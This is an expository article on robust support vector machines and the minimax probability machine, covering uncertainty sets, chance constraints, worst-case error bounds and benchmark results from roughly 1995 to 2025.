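# Robust support vector machines with bounded data uncertainty and chance constraints

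## Support vector machines and robust linear programming before 2001

A robust support vector machine is a classifier trained to allow for errors in the data. An ordinary support vector machine (SVM) learns to separate two classes from labelled examples, and its training treats the coordinates of every example as exact. In the robust versions, an example may lie anywhere in a small region around its recorded position, or it may follow a probability distribution of which only the mean and covariance are known. The classifier must then be right wherever the example lies in that region, or right with at least a stated probability. Researchers in optimization and machine learning developed most of these methods between 2001 and 2012, using the existing theory of SVMs and robust optimization, the study of optimization problems whose numbers are uncertain.

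### The soft-margin classifier

Suppose each example is a vector x of measurements, say of the cells in a tissue sample, with a label y that is +1 for malignant and −1 for benign. A linear classifier predicts the sign of w·x + b, where w is a weight vector and b is an offset. Its boundary, where w·x + b = 0, is a line in two dimensions and a hyperplane in general. If one hyperplane separates the classes, many others usually do too, and the SVM is the separating hyperplane with the widest empty strip around it.

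To find it, fix the scale of w by requiring

y_i(w·x_i + b) ≥ 1 for every training point i.

The edges of the strip are now the hyperplanes where w·x + b equals 1 and −1. The margin is the distance between them, 2/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the Euclidean length of w. The shortest w that satisfies all the constraints therefore gives the widest margin. The points on the edges are the support vectors, and they alone determine the solution.

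Real classes overlap, and then no w satisfies every constraint. Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, gave each point a slack ξ_i, an amount by which it may miss its constraint at a price. In its usual form the soft-margin SVM is the problem

minimize ½‖w‖² + C Σ ξ_i, subject to y_i(w·x_i + b) ≥ 1 − ξ_i and ξ_i ≥ 0.

A point with slack between 0 and 1 is inside the strip but on the correct side of the boundary, while a point with slack above 1 is on the wrong side. The constant C sets the trade-off between a wide margin and small slacks. Cortes and Vapnik wrote the penalty more generally, as C times an increasing convex function of the total slack, and worked through the case of the square. They penalized the size of the violations because minimizing the number of errors is NP-complete, which means no method is known that does it efficiently in general. They also noted that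 the data enter the solution only through dot products. Replacing the dot product with a suitable kernel function gives curved boundaries with little extra computation.

In these formulations, x_i is a constant, so two samples with identical coordinates produce identical constraints, even if one came from a calibrated instrument and the other was read off a dial by eye. Slack lets a recorded point violate its constraint but doesn't account for how far the true point might be from the record. The wide margin does give some protection, which El Ghaoui (2002), in *Robust Convex Optimization in Classification Problems*, described as being against equal spheres of noise around the points. However, spheres of equal size poorly describe the errors of two measurements of such different quality.

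### Uncertainty sets and robust counterparts

Small errors in the data can make an optimal solution violate its constraints badly. The standard example comes from linear programming, where one minimizes a linear function subject to linear inequalities. *Robust Optimization*, by Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, examines one constraint of PILOT4, a test problem with 1,000 variables and 410 constraints. The constraint has coefficients like −15.79081, which presumably describe some device or forecast, and nobody knows them to seven digits. If the uncertain coefficients may be off by 0.1%, the computed optimum can violate the constraint by as much as 450% of its right-hand side. With independent random errors of up to 0.1%, the constraint failed half the time, and the average violation was 125%.

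The left-hand side adds terms in the tens of thousands that nearly cancel, leaving about 23.4, the required minimum. A 0.1% error in the largest uncertain term changes the sum by about 54, more than twice the total. Because the optimum satisfies the constraint with equality, any error that lowers the sum violates it.

Support vectors are in a similar position because they also meet their constraints with equality, so symmetric noise will push about half of them into the strip. Unlike PILOT4, they have a reserve, because y(w·x + b) must fall by a full unit before the classifier gets a point on the edge of the strip wrong. Robustness depends on how much of that unit a perturbation can remove.

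Robust optimization handles uncertain data with a worst-case rule. The modeler specifies an uncertainty set, the set of values the data may take, and accepts only solutions that satisfy the constraints for every member of the set. The problem of finding the best such solution is called the robust counterpart of the original problem. Ben-Tal and colleagues set out the assumptions that make this approach natural: the decision maker must choose before the true data appear, takes responsibility only for data inside the set, and cannot tolerate any constraint violation there. The last assumption suits bridge design better than classification, because the soft margin already allows misclassified training points and penalizes them.

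For an SVM, write the true position of point i as x_i + δ, where the displacement δ ranges over a set U_i. The robust constraint is

y_i(w·(x_i + δ) + b) ≥ 1 − ξ_i for every δ in U_i.

That is infinitely many inequalities, but only the term w·δ changes from one to the next. If U_i is symmetric about zero, they all hold exactly when

y_i(w·x_i + b) − (largest value of w·δ over U_i) ≥ 1 − ξ_i.

So the robust SVM is the ordinary SVM with an extra charge on each constraint, and the whole difficulty lies in computing the charge.

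Two general results from Ben-Tal and colleagues help in choosing the uncertainty set. Replacing the set with its convex hull does not change a robust linear program, so protecting against the corners of a box protects against the entire box. Links between the errors in different constraints also make no difference, because each constraint must hold in its own worst case.

This second result has a drawback for soft-margin SVMs when the errors share a budget, so that they cannot all be large at once. The formulation above fixes every slack in advance at a level that covers that point's own worst case, so the objective adds up worst cases that could never occur together. Nemirovski discusses the same difficulty for a sum of absolute errors in *Selected Topics in Robust Convex Optimization*, and argues that auxiliary variables of this kind should be free to adjust to the data. The problem disappears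 when each point's error is independent of the others', because all the worst cases can then occur together.

### The largest value of w·δ

Start with a box, in which coordinate j of δ may be anything between −s_j and s_j. The sum w·δ splits into separate terms w_jδ_j. Each is largest when δ_j equals s_j with the same sign as w_j, and the total is

Σ s_j|w_j|.

An ellipsoid needs a matrix to describe its shape. Let Σ (here a matrix, not a summation sign) be a covariance matrix, and let δ = κΣ^(1/2)u, where u is any vector of length at most 1 and the multiplier κ scales the whole ellipsoid. Then w·δ = κ(Σ^(1/2)w)·u. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality a dot product is at most the product of the two lengths, with equality when the vectors point the same way, so the maximum is

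κ‖Σ^(1/2)w‖.

For a norm ball, the set of all δ with length at most r in some chosen norm, the largest value of w·δ is r times the dual norm of w. This follows from the definition of the dual norm of w as the largest value of w·δ over all δ of length at most 1. The Euclidean norm is its own dual. The max norm, which is the largest absolute value of a vector's coordinates, and the 1-norm, which is the sum of those absolute values, are dual to each other. A box with equal half-widths is a ball in the max norm, which is why the formula for the box contains absolute values.

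With w = (3, 4), whose Euclidean length is 5, the numbers come out as follows.

| Set of displacements | Worst δ | Largest w·δ |
|---|---|---|
| Box of half-width 0.1 | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 |
| Euclidean ball of radius 0.1 | (0.06, 0.08) | 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 |
| 1-norm ball of radius 0.1 | (0, 0.1) | 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 |

The box adds 0.7 to the required margin and the Euclidean ball adds 0.5, so a recorded point with no slack must reach 1.7 or 1.5 instead of 1, the edge of the strip. The box adds more because its corners stick out beyond the ball, and the gap widens with dimension. With 100 weights of equal size, a box adds ten times as much as a Euclidean ball of the same radius.

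Ellipsoids can also express correlation. Suppose both coordinates of δ have standard deviation 0.1 and κ is 1. If the two errors are uncorrelated, the largest value of w·δ for w = (3, 4) is 0.5, as for the ball. With a correlation of 0.9, it rises to about 0.68 because the errors tend to push w·δ in the same direction. With a correlation of −0.9, the errors mostly cancel and the largest value falls to about 0.18. A box gives the same largest value in all three cases.

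The training procedure chooses w, so it can reduce these penalties by shrinking the weights on unreliable measurements. Lobo, Vandenberghe and colleagues (1998) pointed out in *Applications of second-order cone programming* that the extra norm terms in a robust linear program work as regularization, discouraging large values in the directions where the data are most uncertain.

### From Soyster to interior-point solvers

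The worst-case approach to linear programming is older than the SVM. Soyster (1973), in *Convex Programming with Set-Inclusive Constraints and Applications to Inexact Linear Programming*, replaced the fixed columns of coefficients with convex sets and defined feasibility by set containment. Ben-Tal and colleagues knew of only two publications on the subject in the next two decades. The approach may have drawn little interest partly because Soyster's version is so conservative, in effect assuming that every coefficient takes its worst value at once.

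Interest in robust optimization revived around 1997. In *Robust Solutions to Least-Squares Problems with Uncertain Data*, El Ghaoui and Lebret (1997) studied least squares, which fits a linear model by minimizing squared errors, when the data are unknown but bounded. They showed that minimizing the worst-case error is a form of Tikhonov regularization, an established method that penalizes large coefficients. The assumed bound on the data error determined the size of the penalty, which practitioners otherwise had to tune. In later robust classifiers, a norm penalty could likewise be interpreted as either regularization or protection against data error.

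Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (1998), in *Robust Convex Optimization*, laid out the general theory. Their example was a cantilever truss of thin bars, designed to be as stiff as possible under one load. By their measure of stiffness, a stray force a tenth as large could make it deform more than 3,000 times as much. The robust design was 0.24% worse under the intended load and almost equally stiff under any small stray force. They conceded that worst-case protection can look too cautious where an occasional violation does little harm, but thought it worth trying even there because it often barely worsens the objective. The example supports them, though a truss with many nearly optimal designs is a favourable case. A problem with two heavily overlapping classes might have far fewer nearly optimal solutions.

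Ben-Tal and Nemirovski also insisted that a robust counterpart is useful only if a computer can solve it, and this depends on both the constraint and the set. They showed that an uncertain convex quadratic constraint is manageable with one ellipsoid and NP-hard with a general intersection of ellipsoids. Linear constraints are much better behaved, and the margin constraint of a linear SVM is linear in the data. With a box the robust version needs only linear inequalities, once an extra variable stands in for each |w_j|. With an ellipsoid it becomes

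κ‖Σ^(1/2)w‖ ≤ y_i(w·x_i + b) − 1 + ξ_i,

which bounds a Euclidean length by a linear expression. A problem that minimizes a linear function under constraints of this kind is a second-order cone program (SOCP). The quadratic term ½‖w‖² in the SVM objective is no obstacle, because an additional variable and one more cone constraint can absorb it.

By the late 1990s, second-order cone programs (SOCPs) were practical to solve. Nesterov and Nemirovsky had extended interior-point methods, which move towards the optimum through the inside of the feasible region instead of along its boundary, from linear programs to cone programs. Lobo and colleagues reported that such a method typically needs between 5 and 50 iterations, almost regardless of problem size, and they released code in C. Semidefinite programs are a broader class, whose constraints require a matrix to have no negative eigenvalues. An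 SOCP can be rewritten as one, but Lobo and colleagues advised against it because the work in each iteration then grows with the square of each constraint's dimension instead of the dimension itself. With SOCP methods, making a classifier robust to ellipsoidal uncertainty added only modestly to the computing time.

### Chance constraints

An uncertainty set says which positions are possible and nothing about which are likely. If δ is random, one can ask instead that

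Prob{ y_i(w·(x_i + δ) + b) ≥ 1 − ξ_i } ≥ 1 − ε,

where ε is the failure probability that the designer is willing to accept. This is a chance constraint, an idea that Ben-Tal and colleagues trace to Charnes, Cooper and Symonds in 1958.

When δ is Gaussian with mean zero and covariance Σ, w·δ is Gaussian with standard deviation ‖Σ^(1/2)w‖, and the chance constraint becomes an ellipsoid constraint. Lobo and colleagues showed for linear programs that the probability requirement is equivalent to a cone constraint whose κ is the (1 − ε) quantile of the standard normal distribution, which is about 1.645 for ε = 0.05. With that κ, w = (3, 4) and independent errors of standard deviation 0.1, the term κ‖Σ^(1/2)w‖ is about 0.82.

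In high dimensions, the point is very unlikely to lie in the resulting ellipsoid. With 100 independent errors, a ball of radius 1.645 standard deviations holds almost none of the probability, and a ball that holds 95% of it has a radius of about 11. The small ball is still enough because the constraint depends only on the displacement along w, and random noise rarely lines up with w. Somebody who could choose a displacement of typical length, about ten standard deviations here, could easily break the constraint by aiming it along w.

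Chance constraints are mostly hard to handle outside the Gaussian case. The solutions that satisfy them often form a non-convex set, and Nemirovski notes that even for errors uniform over a cube, no efficient algorithm can compute the probability that the constraint holds to high accuracy unless P = NP. People also seldom know the distribution. One response is to require the constraint to hold with probability 1 − ε under every distribution in some family. If the family contains all distributions on a given set, this requirement is the same as the robust counterpart, because one of those distributions puts all its weight on the worst point. The minimax probability machine of 2001 used an intermediate family, all distributions with a given mean and covariance.

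## The minimax probability machine, 2001 to 2007

Lanckriet, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2001), in *Minimax Probability Machine*, applied the chance constraint to whole classes instead of single training points. They summarized each class by its mean and covariance matrix and looked for the hyperplane with the smallest worst-case error over all distributions that fit this summary. The classifier, called the minimax probability machine (MPM), has no slacks and no constant C to tune. It also has an upper bound on its error rate for future data. Earlier bounds of this kind mostly assumed that the classes were Gaussian or followed some other known distribution.

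### The worst probability of crossing a hyperplane

Consider the positive class, with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, and suppose that μ is on the correct side of the hyperplane. The distance from the mean to the hyperplane, in standard deviations, is

d = (w·μ + b) / ‖Σ^(1/2)w‖.

The numerator is the value of w·x + b at the mean, and the denominator is the standard deviation of w·x within the class. Over all distributions with this mean and covariance, the largest probability that a point falls on the hyperplane or beyond it is exactly

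1/(1 + d²).

Lanckriet and colleagues took this result from a 1963 theorem by Isii, which Bertsimas and Sethuraman had extended in 2000. The theorem is more general, but a short proof is enough for a hyperplane.

Only w·x affects the prediction, so the proof can work in one dimension. Let T be the displacement of a random point from the mean towards the hyperplane, measured in standard deviations. T has mean 0 and variance 1, and the classifier errs when T ≥ d. Choose any number c > 0. Whenever T ≥ d, the square (T + c)² is at least (d + c)². By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity reaches a given level with probability at most its mean divided by that level, so

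Prob{T ≥ d} ≤ (mean of (T + c)²)/(d + c)² = (1 + c²)/(d + c)².

The right-hand side is smallest at c = 1/d, where it equals 1/(1 + d²).

The bound cannot be lowered, because a two-valued distribution attains it. Let T equal d with probability 1/(1 + d²) and −1/d otherwise. Its mean is 0, its variance is 1, and it lands on the hyperplane with exactly the stated probability. To build a matching distribution in n dimensions, we move the point along the direction Σw until its displacement is T, then add independent noise at right angles to w to supply the rest of the covariance. The noise does not change w·x, so the error probability stays the same.

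If the mean lies on the hyperplane, d is 0 and the bound is 1, even though a boundary through the middle of a Gaussian class still gets half of it right. *The Minimum Error Minimax Probability Machine* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2004) explains this with an example of N − 1 points at m and one point at m + σ√N. For large N, the variance is close to σ² and the mean is close to m, but the distant point keeps the mean slightly above m. A boundary at the mean therefore has all the other points on one side, and if that is the wrong side, the accuracy is 1/N.

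### From the bound to a cone program

Let α be the accuracy that the classifier must guarantee for both classes. The worst-case error of a class is at most 1 − α when 1/(1 + d²) ≤ 1 − α, which means d ≥ κ with

κ = √(α/(1 − α)).

Mark the two classes with + and −, and write s₊ = ‖Σ₊^(1/2)w‖ and s₋ = ‖Σ₋^(1/2)w‖ for the standard deviations of w·x. The two requirements are then

w·μ₊ + b ≥ κs₊ and −(w·μ₋ + b) ≥ κs₋.

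These constraints have the same form as the margin constraints for ellipsoidal uncertainty, except that each is centred on a class mean and none requires a margin of 1. Because κ increases with α, the largest κ gives the best guarantee.

The offset b now drops out. The constraints require b to lie between κs₊ − w·μ₊ and −w·μ₋ − κs₋, and such a b exists exactly when

w·(μ₊ − μ₋) ≥ κ(s₊ + s₋).

Multiplying w by a positive number makes no difference here, so one can fix its scale by setting w·(μ₊ − μ₋) = 1. The largest possible κ is then 1/(s₊ + s₋), and the whole problem becomes

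minimize ‖Σ₊^(1/2)w‖ + ‖Σ₋^(1/2)w‖ subject to w·(μ₊ − μ₋) = 1.

This is a second-order cone program with one unknown per feature, regardless of the number of training points. Its solution gives κ* = 1/(s₊ + s₋) and the offset b = κ*s₊ − w·μ₊, and the worst-case error of each class is 1/(1 + κ*²). The program lacks a useful solution only when the two classes have the same mean, in which case no hyperplane guarantees anything.

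Interior-point methods solve the program in a number of steps that grows with the cube of the number of features. Lanckriet and colleagues considered this comparable to training an SVM, but they used a simpler method that holds the two lengths in the objective fixed, solves a weighted least-squares problem for w, recomputes the lengths and repeats. The objective never increases, and the iterations converge to the global minimum.

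The program closely resembles Fisher discriminant analysis, a much older method that minimizes s₊² + s₋² under the same constraint. *Robust Fisher Discriminant Analysis*, by Kim, Magnani and Boyd, compares the two criteria. Fisher's has a closed-form solution, with w proportional to (Σ₊ + Σ₋)⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), but El Ghaoui objected that it offers no clear way to compute b and has no clear probabilistic interpretation. If the two covariance matrices are equal or proportional, both methods give the same direction. Otherwise the directions can differ. Suppose there are two candidate directions, and the means are equally far apart along each. The classes have standard deviations of 1 and 3 along the first direction, and both have 2.2 along the second. The MPM criterion gives the first direction, where the sum of the standard deviations is 4 rather than 4.4, while Fisher's gives the second, where the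 sum of their squares is 9.68 rather than 10.

### Two growing ellipsoids

The points within κ standard deviations of a class mean form the ellipsoid {μ + Σ^(1/2)u : ‖u‖ ≤ κ}. The largest value of w·δ over points μ + δ in this ellipsoid is κ‖Σ^(1/2)w‖, so the two MPM constraints hold exactly when the hyperplane has one whole ellipsoid on each side. Both ellipsoids have the same κ and grow as it increases. As long as there is a gap between them, a hyperplane fits into it and κ can still increase. At κ* they touch, and the only hyperplane that still separates them is their common tangent at the point of contact, which is the decision boundary.

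In El Ghaoui's two-dimensional illustration, the ellipsoids are separate at κ = 1, 2 and 2.6 and touch at κ = 2.87. The worst-case error is therefore 1/(1 + 2.87²), or 10.8%.

A point's Mahalanobis distance to a class is the number of standard deviations between the point and the class mean, measured in this way. *A Robust Minimax Approach to Classification* (Lanckriet, El Ghaoui and colleagues, 2002) described the MPM as minimizing the maximum of the Mahalanobis distances to the two classes. The point of contact solves this problem because it is κ* standard deviations from both means, and every other point is farther than that from at least one.

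*A Unified Robust Classification Model* (Takeda, Mitsugi and Kanamori, 2012) derives both the MPM and the SVM from one problem, in which each class has a set of possible representative points and the classifier must separate the two sets as well as it can. If the sets are ellipsoids of size κ*, the problem gives the MPM. If each set is the convex hull of the training points of its class, the problem gives the SVM without slack. Smaller hulls, which limit the weight of any single point, give a form of the soft-margin SVM. An SVM therefore depends on the points nearest the other class, whereas every training point affects the MPM through the mean and covariance.

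### Gaussian classes and the price of caution

For Gaussian classes, the accuracy at a distance of κ standard deviations is Φ(κ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This accuracy also increases with κ, so the best hyperplane is again the one with the largest κ. Lanckriet and colleagues concluded that assuming Gaussian classes leaves the MPM's hyperplane unchanged and only lowers the predicted error.

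If two classes have means 4 apart and a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, the ellipsoids are spheres that meet halfway, so κ* = 2 and the guaranteed error is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. For Gaussian classes the error would be 2.3%. The distribution that attains 20% puts probability 0.2 on the boundary, at distance 2 from the mean, and probability 0.8 at distance 0.5 on the other side of the mean. Its mean displacement is 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0, and its variance is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 1.

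Few real measurements look like that. *Optimally Training a Cascade Classifier* (2010) gives the MPM constraint for several families of distributions, from arbitrary to Gaussian. Classical inequalities show how much each further assumption tightens the bound at two standard deviations.

| What is known about w·x in the class | Largest error at d = 2 |
|---|---|
| Mean and variance | 20% |
| Also symmetric about the mean | 12.5% |
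| Also has a single peak | 5.6% |
| Gaussian | 2.3% |

Assuming symmetry alone reduces the worst-case error by more than a third, because the distribution that attains 20% is very lopsided. Huang and colleagues likewise found that how tight the bound is depends on the direction in which the data are skewed. Using skewness in the bound would be the natural improvement, but they cited Popescu and Bertsimas's result that computing the best bound from third or higher moments is NP-hard in general.

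The extra class separation needed for a worst-case guarantee rises steeply with the accuracy required. Guaranteeing 99% accuracy needs κ = 9.95, while Gaussian classes reach 99% at κ = 2.33. If the two classes have equal standard deviations, their means must be almost 20 standard deviations apart instead of fewer than 5. In *Bayes-optimal minimax probability machines*, Maldonado, López and colleagues later adapted two variants of the MPM to Gaussian classes, because the worst-case assumption may not suit data that are close to Gaussian.

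### Guaranteed and measured accuracy

Lanckriet and colleagues tested the MPM on five standard data sets. They averaged the results over 50 random splits of each set, using 90% of the data for training and 10% for testing. The table shows their figures for the linear classifier. The values in the column for Gaussian classes are calculated by converting each guaranteed accuracy into κ and then into Φ(κ).

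| Data set | Guaranteed accuracy | Measured accuracy | Accuracy if classes were Gaussian | Linear SVM, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twonorm | 80.2% | 96.0% | 97.8% | 95.6% |
| Breast cancer | 84.4% | 97.2% | 99.0% | 92.6% |
| Ionosphere | 63.3% | 85.4% | 90.5% | 87.8% |
| Pima diabetes | 31.2% | 73.8% | 75.0% | 70.1% |
| Sonar | 62.4% | 75.1% | 90.1% | 75.9% |

The measured accuracy exceeded the guarantee on all five data sets, by 13 to 43 percentage points. The MPM was more accurate than the linear SVM on three of them. A kernel version raised both the guaranteed and the measured accuracy on all five.

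Twonorm is an artificial problem with two Gaussian classes in 20 dimensions, with unit covariance and means 4 apart. This is the worked example above, and the guarantee of 80.2% almost exactly matches the theoretical 80%. On Pima, a set of medical records, the guarantee is below the 50% expected from random guessing. The classes overlap so much that κ is only 0.67, and the guarantee has to hold even for the worst-case distribution at that distance. The Gaussian formula comes within about two percentage points of the measured accuracy on Twonorm, breast cancer and Pima, so it would have been a much better forecast there than the guarantee. On Sonar it is 15 percentage points too high, and non-Gaussian classes may not be the only reason. Sonar has 60 features and only 208 examples, which is very little data for estimating two covariance matrices.

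The guarantees are even weaker with more than two classes. Kitahara, Mizuno and Nakata (2007), in *An Extension of a Minimax Approach to Multiple Classification*, gave each class its own linear function and assigned a point to the class with the lowest value. They knew of no efficient way to minimize the worst-case error of this rule, so they minimized the largest worst-case probability of confusing one class with another. With m classes, the true worst-case error may be up to m − 1 times as large. On the iris data, which have three classes, the pairwise guarantee was 78.0%, so the overall guarantee is only 56%. The accuracy was 98.0%, measured on the same points used to estimate the means and covariances. On a vehicle data set with four classes, the pairwise guarantee was 25.4%, which is too low to give any overall guarantee once the error is multiplied by 3, although the classifier was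 right 78.0% of the time.

### Errors in the estimated moments

The guarantee covers new points from the same distributions, not points that an opponent has moved. It also assumes that the means and covariances are exact, but in practice they are estimated from the training data. Strohmann, Belitski and colleagues wrote that the method assumes only that these estimates are good, but good estimates are hard to get when there are many features and little data.

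The 2002 journal version of the method included a correction for estimation error, which El Ghaoui also presented that year. It assumes that the true mean of each class is within ν standard deviations of the estimate. The true covariance matrix may differ from its estimate by any matrix whose Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is at most ρ. For a given w, the worst covariance error adds ρ‖w‖² to the variance of w·x. Adding ρ to every diagonal entry of the covariance matrix has the same effect. The worst error in the mean brings the class ν standard deviations closer to the hyperplane. Together they turn the constraint for the positive class into

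w·μ₊ + b ≥ (κ + ν)‖(Σ₊ + ρI)^(1/2)w‖,

where μ₊ and Σ₊ are now the estimates and I is the identity matrix. The negative class changes in the same way.

To train the robust classifier, one solves the original program with Σ + ρI in place of Σ and subtracts ν from the resulting κ*. The worst-case error is 1/(1 + (κ* − ν)²), or 1 if ν exceeds κ*. Covariance errors act as regularization, much like the data errors in El Ghaoui and Lebret's least-squares problem. They can change the direction of the hyperplane, and because ρI adds the same amount to every variance, the features should be on comparable scales. Errors in the mean don't move the hyperplane if ν is the same for both classes, but they quickly weaken the guarantee. In El Ghaoui's example, where κ* = 2.87, an error of ν = 1 would raise the bound from 10.8% to 22.2%. His figure uses ν = 1.87, which reduces κ to 1 and raises the bound to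 50%.

An error of that size is plausible for small data sets. The mean of N points in n dimensions is typically about √(n/N) standard deviations from the true mean. For Sonar, with 60 features and about 94 training points per class, this distance is 0.8. Subtracting it from κ* = 1.29 lowers the guaranteed accuracy from 62.4% to about 19%, before accounting for errors in the covariance matrices.

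Huang and colleagues constructed a small example in which the stated accuracy was too high. They drew 10 training points per class from two Gaussian distributions in the plane, with means 6 apart, and trained an MPM on the estimated moments. Its stated accuracy under the Gaussian formula was 99.1%, but its test accuracy was 93.0%. With the true moments, the MPM would have had an accuracy of about 98.6%. The robust version had a stated accuracy of 87.3% and a test accuracy of 98.0%. This is a favourable test of the correction, since they calculated ν and ρ from the true moments, which are unknown in practice.

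The false figure of 99.1% came from the Gaussian formula. The distribution-free guarantee for the same classifier would have been about 85%, which the measured 93.0% satisfies. The 1/(1 + κ²) bound was loose enough to hold despite the estimation error. The plain guarantees also held on their six benchmark data sets, by enough of a margin that Huang and colleagues did not run the robust version. The MPM's guarantee is thus more reliable in practice than its derivation from estimated moments would suggest, largely because it is so loose.

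When the true moments are unknown, ν and ρ have to be estimated from the data. Kim and colleagues used resampling for their robust version of Fisher's method, in which covariance errors also add a multiple of the identity. They drew 100 training sets from the original one, computed the means and covariances of each, and set the uncertainty according to how much these varied. With small training sets, the robust method was substantially more accurate than the ordinary one on Sonar and Ionosphere, but the advantage disappeared as the training sets grew.

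Cousins and Shawe-Taylor (2017), in *High-Probability Minimax Probability Machines*, replaced the resampling step with theoretical bounds on the difference between true and estimated moments. These bounds hold with high probability, and the method finds the classifier with the smallest worst-case error under them. Each class is regularized in proportion to the uncertainty of its moments, so a class with few examples tends to get more regularization. Their experiments supported the view that this gives better classifiers when data are limited. The guarantee now holds only with high probability over the choice of training data.

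Minimax risk classifiers, which Mazuelas and colleagues introduced in 2020, include a similar tolerance from the start. In the formulation used in *Efficient Large-Scale Learning of Minimax Risk Classifiers* (2025), the expected values of chosen features must be within a stated margin of their training averages. The classifier minimizes the worst-case error over all joint distributions of points and labels that satisfy this condition.

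### Unequal and preset error rates

The MPM gives both classes the same worst-case error, which is rarely the best choice if one class is more common, more spread out or more important. Huang and colleagues let the guaranteed accuracies α₊ and α₋ differ and maximized their weighted average,

θα₊ + (1 − θ)α₋,

where θ is the proportion of positive cases. They called the result the minimum error minimax probability machine.

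One of their examples has two Gaussian classes that differ in spread. Along the horizontal axis, the positive class has mean 3 and standard deviation 2, and the negative class has mean −1 and standard deviation 1. The MPM places the boundary at 0.333, which is 1.33 standard deviations from both means, so each class has an error of 9.1%. With equal class sizes and the Gaussian formula, the new method places it at 0.660. The error rises to 12.1% for the positive class and falls to 4.8% for the negative class, and the average falls to 8.5%.

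This freedom makes the optimization harder. When one guaranteed accuracy is fixed, any local maximum of the other is also its global maximum, so Huang and colleagues solved that problem repeatedly while searching for the best value of the fixed accuracy. That search can in principle stop at a local maximum that is not global. They saw no sign of this on their data sets and argued that it is unlikely when the classes are well separated.

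The gains were uneven. With a linear classifier on Ionosphere, the guarantee rose from 63.4% to 74.5% and the measured accuracy from 84.8% to 88.5%. On the other five data sets, the measured accuracy changed by 1 percentage point or less. On Pima, the overall guarantee rose from 32.0% to 41.3%, but this average combined 62.9% for one class with 0.9% for the other. The published figures are consistent only if the 0.9% belongs to the smaller class, the patients with diabetes. Minimizing the average worst-case error therefore left almost no guarantee for the people the test is meant to find. Labeling everyone healthy would be correct for about 65% of the records, well above the guaranteed 41.3%.

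For such cases, Huang and colleagues proposed the biased minimax probability machine, which maximizes the guaranteed accuracy for the important class while keeping the guaranteed accuracy for the other class at or above a chosen minimum. The usual alternative is to weight the two kinds of error differently, but no formula connects a weight to an error rate, so users must choose the weights by trial and error. On heart disease data, lowering the minimum for healthy people raised the measured accuracy for patients, and the measured accuracy for each class always stayed above its guarantee.

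Saketha Nath and Bhattacharyya (2007), in *Maximum Margin Classifiers with Specified False Positive and False Negative Error Rates*, fixed the guaranteed accuracies of both classes in advance. That fixes a κ for each class and leaves the margin as the quantity to optimize. In the notation used here, their problem is

minimize ½‖w‖² subject to w·μ₊ + b ≥ 1 + κ₊s₊ and −(w·μ₋ + b) ≥ 1 + κ₋s₋.

Because of the 1 in each constraint, a point must lie beyond the edge of the strip, not just beyond the boundary, with the required probability. Geometrically, the ellipsoids now have fixed sizes, and the margin is the distance between them. Saketha Nath and Bhattacharyya computed this distance with an iterative algorithm.

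The two accuracies must be compatible. In the earlier example, with means 4 apart and standard deviations of 1, the margin is 4 − κ₊ − κ₋. Requiring 50% for both classes gives κ = 1 for each and a margin of 2. At 75% the margin shrinks to 0.54, and at 80% it reaches zero, where the ellipsoids touch and the boundary is that of the MPM. Requiring 90% for one class gives it κ = 3, so the guarantee for the other must stay below 50%. Takeda and colleagues extended the method to ellipsoids that overlap, but the resulting problem is non-convex.

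Maldonado, Carrasco and López (2019), in *Regularized minimax probability machine*, considered it a drawback that users had to choose the error rates in advance. They instead minimized ½‖w‖² plus a weighted sum of the two worst-case error rates, and reported better predictions than the unregularized methods on benchmark data. Unlike the original cone program, their problem is non-convex, so it may have local optima that are not the best solution.

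## Boxes and ellipsoids around each training point, 2002 to 2006

The minimax probability machine describes each class by one mean and one covariance matrix, so it cannot account for some measurements being more accurate than others. Doing so requires a separate uncertainty set for each training point. The simplest choice, a sphere of the same size around every point, gives the ordinary SVM.

### The SVM as a search for the largest spheres

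When two classes are separable and r is small enough, some hyperplane has the sphere of radius r around each training point entirely on its correct side. El Ghaoui observed in 2002 that the hyperplane allowing the largest r is the hard-margin SVM, the version without slack.

To prove it, take any hyperplane that separates the recorded points. A displacement of length r can lower y_i(w·x_i + b) by at most r‖w‖, so the whole sphere around x_i is on the correct side exactly when

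y_i(w·x_i + b) ≥ r‖w‖.

The largest r for this hyperplane is therefore the smallest value of y_i(w·x_i + b)/‖w‖ over the training points. Multiplying w and b by the same positive number does not change that ratio, so we can scale them to make the smallest y_i(w·x_i + b) equal 1. The largest r is then 1/‖w‖. To find the hyperplane with the largest r, we minimize ‖w‖ subject to y_i(w·x_i + b) ≥ 1. This is the hard-margin SVM, and its r is half the margin.

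Giving every training point an uncertainty sphere of the same fixed radius r does not change the hyperplane that a hard-margin SVM chooses. The robust constraint y_i(w·x_i + b) ≥ 1 + r‖w‖ requires every point to be at least 1/‖w‖ + r from the hyperplane. Because r is the same for every point, the best hyperplane is still the one farthest from its nearest points, and only the reported margin 2/‖w‖ changes, falling by 2r.

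Other shapes do change the hyperplane. El Ghaoui replaced the spheres with sets of the form {x_i + rPu}, where P is a matrix that gives every set the same shape and u ranges over a unit ball. If P is symmetric, the proof goes through with the appropriate dual norm in place of ‖w‖:

- for boxes, minimize the 1-norm ‖Pw‖₁;
- for ellipsoids, minimize the Euclidean length ‖Pw‖.

The constraints stay the same. The box problem is a linear program, and the ellipsoid problem becomes a quadratic program once the length is squared.

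The ellipsoid version is an ordinary SVM in new coordinates. Replacing x with P⁻¹x and w with Pw leaves w·x unchanged and turns every ellipsoid into a sphere. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation before training an SVM amounts to choosing such an ellipsoid. No such change of coordinates turns the box version into an ordinary SVM. The box version's linear program also tends to set many weights to exactly zero, because it has an optimal solution at a corner of the feasible region.

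### A separate set for every point

When the sets differ from point to point, no single change of coordinates can turn them all into spheres. The soft-margin SVM then needs a separate worst-case term in each margin constraint. This term is Σ_j s_ij|w_j| for a box with half-widths s_ij and ‖P_iw‖ for an ellipsoid with shape matrix P_i. A point with a large set must be farther from the boundary than a point with a small one, and how much farther depends on the direction of w.

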